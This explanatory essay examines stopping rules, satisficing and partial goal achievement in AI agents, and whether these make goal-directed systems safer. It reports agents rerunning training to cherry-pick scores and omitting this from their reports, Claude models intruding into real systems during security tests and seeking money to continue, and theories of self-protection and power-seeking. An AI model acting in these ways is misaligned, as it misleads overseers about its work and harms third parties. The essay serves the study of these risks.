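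Giving up on a method after three failed experiments may have looked reasonable to an agent at the time. Suppose the agent was initially 90% sure that the method works, and that a working method shows a gain in 70% of small experiments while a useless one does so in 20%. After three failures, the odds that the method works fall from 9 to 9 × (0.3/0.8)³ ≈ 0.47, or a probability of 32%. An agent that also considered a programming error would do better to check its code than to give up or run a fourth experiment, so choosing the right next step can matter more than deciding whether to continue.

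### Presenting partial work as complete

In the main part of Epoch's experiment, the agents GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the published method, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training slower. The figure fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for the slowdown and excluded improvements outside the task. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

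After making little progress, Fable 5 and Sol both repeated almost identical training runs and used the best scores. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports also described the new methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

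Reporting the best of several runs can raise a score considerably through random variation alone. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The agents' use of processor time had improved the reported score without improving the method.

Owen and Bye say it isn't clear how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In each case, the person who delegated the task has to check everything, which takes away much of the benefit of delegating.

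Some forms of false reporting seem easy to reduce. Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5 to check each claim about its progress against its tool results, and to "only report work you can point to evidence for". In the company's tests, this nearly eliminated made-up status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. It would help less with Epoch's agents, whose reports gave real best scores but left out the other runs.

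Agents can also complete every visible step and still not answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

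NARS calculates each task's achieving level by a fixed formula, whereas a language-model agent usually describes its progress in prose. Epoch's results show that these descriptions can overstate the agent's progress. A developer who wants partial results needs an independent measure of them, such as a set of tests that the agent can't choose or repeat.

### Which stopping rule agents follow

Simon's answer to how far a system should take a task fits today's agents better than the other two do. An agent works until its result seems good enough, and the effort level raises or lowers that standard. Unlike Simon's house seller, the agent has no stated aspiration level. Training has shaped the standard, and the developer estimates that standard by trying the agent on sample tasks.

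A developer who chooses an effort level by comparing success rates with costs is doing something close to metareasoning. But the developer chooses once for a whole class of tasks, whereas Russell and Wefald's Othello program chose its computations one at a time.

Language-model agents use budgets in a way that has little in common with NARS. An agent typically works on one assignment with its own budget, so it doesn't have to weigh that assignment against everything else its owner wants. Compaction is a little like forgetting, since both discard material to make room. A monthly spending cap makes many tasks share one resource but doesn't rank them, so a trivial request early in the month could use money that an urgent one needs later.

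Whether training has taught models something like the value of computation, the expected improvement in a decision less the cost of thinking, is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues start from a goal that includes both parts. An agent that stops at step t scores

γᵗ × r

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later answers worth less. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the doctor has a 30% chance of a correct diagnosis. The next question will add nothing, but the one after it will raise the chance to 80%. Counting from now, stopping is worth 0.30, one more question 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, and two more 0.95² × 0.80 = 0.72. A good stopping model would carry on, while the one-step rule would stop, as it did on the hill road.

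The training they used is simpler. The medical examples mark a large jump in accuracy, with no deduction for the questions asked. One version added reinforcement learning with an aspiration level, rewarding the model for stopping when the chance of a correct diagnosis was at least 50% and for continuing when it was lower. The mathematics examples come closer to the value of computation because they compare answering now with continuing. But they count stopping as right only if it gives a better chance of success, with no deduction for the tokens used, so a model that learned from them perfectly would still use any number of tokens for a tiny gain.

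Claude's adaptive reasoning also covers part of the formula. According to Anthropic, the model estimates the benefit of reasoning by considering how complex a request is and whether reasoning would improve the answer. The effort level takes the place of a penalty on further reasoning. The model reasons more on harder problems and less at lower effort, as the formula requires, but this doesn't show that it balances the benefit against the penalty correctly.

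Researchers could test whether an agent has learned to weigh the cost of thinking by giving it the same problem with different stated token prices and stakes. Such an agent would reason longer about a smudged label on a parcel of medicine than about an equally smudged label on a parcel of socks, and it would stop sooner on both when tokens were more expensive.

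## Whether partial accomplishment makes goal-directed systems safer

An agent that takes its own token use into account may still ignore the harm it does to other people. The courier robot could trace a parcel by breaking into the clinic's records, which might be quick and use few resources. Some AI safety researchers worry that very capable systems would do similar things on a large scale, taking whatever resources and control would help them. If the danger comes from pursuing one goal as far as possible, a system that leaves most of its tasks partly done might seem safer.

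### The exchange between Wang and Muehlhauser

In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Pei Wang disagree about whether designers can make an advanced AI system safe by choosing its goals well. Muehlhauser then ran the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the safety of such systems.

Muehlhauser relies on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means are useful for almost any end. It builds on Stephen Omohundro's argument, which Self-Aware Systems' *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) summarises, that goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from being changed. A robot whose goal is to deliver parcels would deliver fewer if someone gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to stop them.

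Wang gives two reasons why well-chosen goals can't guarantee safety. The first is goal alienation, which arises because a system's derived goals depend on its experience, which designers can't fully control. The second is that a system with the right goals can still do damage through ignorance when it meets a new situation. Wang compares making AI safe to bringing up a child, where education helps but nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals.

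Muehlhauser accepts that a system's means will change with experience, but expects an advanced system to protect its final goals. He also argues that such a system becomes more predictable in one respect as it gains knowledge and resources. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal is to finish the video game Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, we can be fairly confident that it will succeed, even if we can't predict its moves.

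This argument fits NARS less well than it fits an ideal agent. A system can protect its final goals only if it can identify them and predict what would change them, and NARS keeps only a limited record of where its goals came from. Bostrom allows that an agent may discard part of its goals if storing them takes more resources than they are likely to be worth. NARS may therefore resist a designer's corrections less than an ideal agent would. But it can also lose goals that a designer adds for safety. A robot that gradually loses its goal of making deliveries could lose its goal of protecting pedestrians in the same way.

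They also disagree about what researchers should do. Muehlhauser wants safety research to speed up and work on AI's capabilities to slow down. Wang replies that nobody has enough evidence to ask others to slow down, and that researchers can't make a system safe before they know how to build it. One reader commented that if building AI is like raising a child, but with an even less certain outcome, that looks like a reason to slow down. I think this follows from Wang's premises, though it doesn't show that a slowdown would work.

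### Resources are useful for almost every goal

In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang (2012) calls it "very likely" that advanced systems will form goals of acquiring resources and protecting themselves. But Wang adds that a system with many goals, some of which it can only partly achieve, has to compromise between them, so it need not pursue resources at all costs. People also have goals that would be dangerous if they pursued them without limit, and Wang thinks the solution for both people and machines is to keep such goals from becoming dominant.

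Thorstad (2024) similarly argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that anyone who claims AI will disempower humanity has to show that it would want power enough to sacrifice everything else it cares about. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

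The way NARS combines goals makes this kind of restraint possible but fragile. Suppose the courier robot considers taking a spare battery from a school's storeroom. As in the hill-road example, each goal that the battery would help achieve gives the act of taking it a desire-value with a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.73. The goal of leaving other people's property alone gives the act a frequency of 0.2 with the same confidence. The robot adopts taking the battery as a goal if the combined expectation is above 0.6.

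| Goals the battery would help | Goals against taking it | Combined expectation | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.79 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0.71 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0.77 | Yes |

One objection outweighs one reason for taking the battery, but not two reasons. Resources help with many goals, so evidence for acquiring them can build up until it becomes the dominant goal that Wang wants to prevent. A designer could strengthen the goal about property, but the protection would then come from that goal and its strength, not from the number of goals or their partial achievement.

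Compromising between goals gives a system no reason to hold back from taking something if none of its goals counts against taking it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove a result of this kind for an agent that maximises utility. They divide the world into regions and suppose that the agent doesn't care what happens in one of them. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that gains resources in that region without permanently using any up, such as building solar panels that generate at least as much energy as it took to make them. If the agent can spare the resources to start, adding a cheap lunch to its plans never makes the outcome worse by its own standards, and makes it better if the new resources are useful elsewhere.

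The agent in the proof has unlimited time to find the best plan, so the proof doesn't apply directly to NARS. A limited system might never notice the solar panels. But overlooking an opportunity doesn't give a system a reason to refuse it, and the system may overlook fewer opportunities as it improves.

### Whether a modest target limits an agent

Another way to limit a system is to give it a small task. An agent designed to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more steel, but one designed to make exactly 32 seems to have no use for more once it has made them. Bostrom objects that the agent can never be certain it has succeeded. It could count the paperclips again, test whether they meet the specification, and then check its tests. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if no other action would serve its goal better, the agent will keep checking and acquiring whatever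 helps it check.

A system with insufficient knowledge can never be certain that it has accomplished a task. In NARS, for example, confidence never reaches 1. Suppose a courier robot is 99% sure that it has left a parcel safely at the clinic, and each check would find and correct 90% of the remaining failures. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009, and the gain from another check never reaches zero.

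An agent that maximises its average score on Simon's two-valued scale will still try to make success as probable as possible, so the scale doesn't solve the problem by itself. Simon's agent stops only because it takes the first satisfactory option. In NARS, other tasks would take time away from the checking, unless the parcel were the only task left.

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) considers two replies to Bostrom. The agent could round a high enough probability up to certainty, or subtract a small penalty from its utility for each further action. If the robot treats 99.9% as certain, it stops after one check. If the penalty is 0.0005 per check, where success is worth 1, it stops after two, because the third would gain only 0.00009. The penalty works like the one metareasoning places on computation, but it also covers physical actions.

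Both replies stop the endless checking in this example, but neither controls how the robot reaches its target. If ordinary care gets the robot only to 98%, a threshold of 99.9% gives it a reason to try something drastic, such as locking the clinic's doors so that nobody can move the parcel. Locking the doors could also be worthwhile under the charge, since it is a single action and may raise the chance of success by much more than 0.0005. The charge would prevent this only if it reflected the harm to patients as well as the robot's effort, and the designer would have to know how to measure that harm.

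### Whether a satisficer would become a maximiser

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) raises a different problem, that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program might turn itself into a maximiser. Armstrong's satisficer can stop once its expected utility reaches a set level. If it values each paperclip at 1 and its level is 9, it can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten, so it doesn't need to keep counting. But becoming a maximiser might be the easiest way to reach that level.

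A reader supplied an example in which a satisficer can succeed only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a level of 9, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 paperclips or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer, she knows she would accept the 9, so her expected prize is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her level. As a maximiser, she would refuse the 9 and get 10, raising her expected prize to 9, so she rewrites herself as one before the toss.

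Sally wouldn't need to do this if she could choose a whole strategy at the start and stick to it, because "refuse the first prize" already averages 9. Armstrong concludes that a satisficer of this kind would often act like a maximiser anyway. That is true in the game show, but in an easier game several strategies would reach the required level, and the satisficer could choose any of them. The argument therefore shows that a satisficer may find becoming a maximiser acceptable, but not that it would generally prefer to become one.

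How a designer writes the target also matters. An agent that needs an average of 9 paperclips would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is 10. An agent that counts no more than 9 paperclips in any outcome would reject this gamble, but it would still have a reason to keep checking the paperclips it has. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes research on agents that try to make the average of some quantity equal a target instead of maximizing it. This removes the reason to overshoot, but many plans, including reckless ones, can have the same average, so the designer needs another rule for choosing between them.

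Simon's rule of taking the first acceptable option might make goal-directed systems safer. A courier robot that starts with its usual routes will normally find an acceptable one long before it considers rewriting itself. The danger is greater when all the usual routes fail. A designer might then prefer a robot that lowers its aspiration level to one that searches more widely, since a wider search is more likely to turn up a harmful option. But the first robot will leave more of its difficult tasks partly done.

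### Power-seeking without maximising

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, ask whether agents that don't maximise still tend to keep their options open. They use a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man in which going left means immediate death and going right leads to either an apple or a cherry.

Suppose the agent values the three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser picks the outcome worth 10. A satisficer that accepts any outcome worth at least 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. The table shows how likely each agent is to survive under each of the six possible orders.

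| Value of death | Value of apple | Value of cherry | Maximiser survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | | 67% | 67% |

The satisficer never favours death, and on average it survives as often as the maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this for any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options. They call such agents retargetable, because swapping the values of two outcomes can redirect the agent from one to the other. If staying alive leads to many more outcomes than dying does, the agent favours staying alive under most ways of assigning values to outcomes.

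The result is a count of possible goals, not a measure of how strongly an agent wants power. An agent that ignored the values and picked an outcome at random would also survive 67% of the time. Thorstad adds that designers don't choose goals at random, so we can't predict what their systems will do by counting all possible goals. He also objects that theorems about avoiding death or keeping options open don't show that an agent would take power from people. Turner had reservations too, and in a post with the same title as the paper, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, he calls the usual worries about utility maximisation "subtly misguided".

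The theorem does undermine the idea that satisficing is safe in itself. Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better training makes agents more retargetable. Their example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an early learning program called DQN never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could have sent it anywhere else. An agent like this leaves the game unfinished because it lacks ability, and that limit disappears as agents improve.

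### Choosing from the better ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute later became, proposed building a limit into the choice of action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her design, the quantilizer, with the example of a system that has to win money on the stock market. A maximiser might cause a crash along the way if nobody told it that crashes matter. A quantilizer works as follows:

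1. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving, such as what human couriers do.
2. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If q is 0.1, the chosen tenth of the distribution expands to fill the whole, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as before. If P(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's, then

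Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by the harm each action does and summing over all actions shows that expected harm is at most 1/q times what it is under the base distribution. The bound holds even if the designer does not know which actions are harmful, as long as harm is never negative.

Suppose the scores of human couriers' plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one plan in a million is disastrous but looks excellent to the robot.

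| q | Average score | Chance of the disastrous plan, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the couriers) | 0.50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 in 1,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first step, while the risk can grow tenfold with each step. A maximiser would always choose the disastrous plan if it looked best.

The main objection is that quantilizing works only when good actions are already fairly common. If one courier in a million would think of a plan that solves the problem, the robot needs a q of about one in a million to find it reliably, and the limit on harm becomes a million times the base level. The base distribution must also be safe. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over outcomes, so these quantilizers tend to keep their options open, as the satisficer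 in Pac-Man does.

The limit also weakens over a series of decisions. If the robot quantilizes each of six steps separately with q = 0.1, a sequence of steps can become 10⁶ times as likely as it is among human couriers. A disastrous sequence that they follow one time in a million could become certain. Choosing the whole sequence at once keeps the factor at ten, but the robot can't respond freely to news that arrives on the way.

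### Services with limited tasks

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested limiting an AI system's job instead of its choice of action. In this model, advanced AI consists of many services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. One service might plan the courier's route, return the answer and stop, while another reads smudged labels. Neither needs a lasting goal, so neither has much reason to acquire resources for later or to resist being switched off.

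The main objection is that people may not want to stop at narrow, limited services. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* notes that advanced AI need not seek power by default in Drexler's model, though there may be pressures in that direction. A courier company saves more work by handing over a whole day's deliveries than by calling a separate service for each decision. Language-model agents that work for hours already go beyond narrow services. Combining services can also undo their limits, since a program can plan all day by repeatedly calling a planner that is limited to ten seconds per call.

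More recently, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent as pursuing a goal within limits on its information, resources, authority and time. The paper treats budgets, requests for human help and decisions about when to stop as parts of one problem. The limit on authority matters because a token budget limits how much an agent does but not what it may access. An agent with 1,000 tokens and the password to a company's database could do more harm than one with a million tokens and no password.

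### Reckless pursuit of a limited task

An agent can do harm while pursuing a narrow task. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information in what its instructions described as a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

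The task was limited and had a definite end, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond it. The models also didn't work with other agents or try to hide what they had done. Even so, one model tried to obtain money to pay for something it needed in order to continue. This is a small-scale example of a system acquiring resources as a means to an end, even though its goal was modest.

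The incidents partly support Wang's claim that ignorance can cause harm, because the models had false information about where they were. One model stopped its attack once it realised the systems were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the test. Anthropic doesn't think ignorance is the whole explanation. It found that the models tended to misread or dismiss evidence that gave them reason to stop, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. In the most serious case, stronger hints that the systems were real had little effect on the model's behaviour, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop.

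Newer models behaved this way less often when Anthropic recreated the situation, but still at rates it calls concerning. These tests were simulations, so they may not show how the models would act in a real system. Anthropic thinks the incidents are unlikely to recur in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack and additional safeguards are in place.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. This supports firm limits on what an agent can reach, though such limits can fail, as they did here. In one case, which Anthropic has studied in less depth, the model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon the task. Anthropic has since added a test in which the task has no permitted solution, so a model can pass only by leaving it unfinished.
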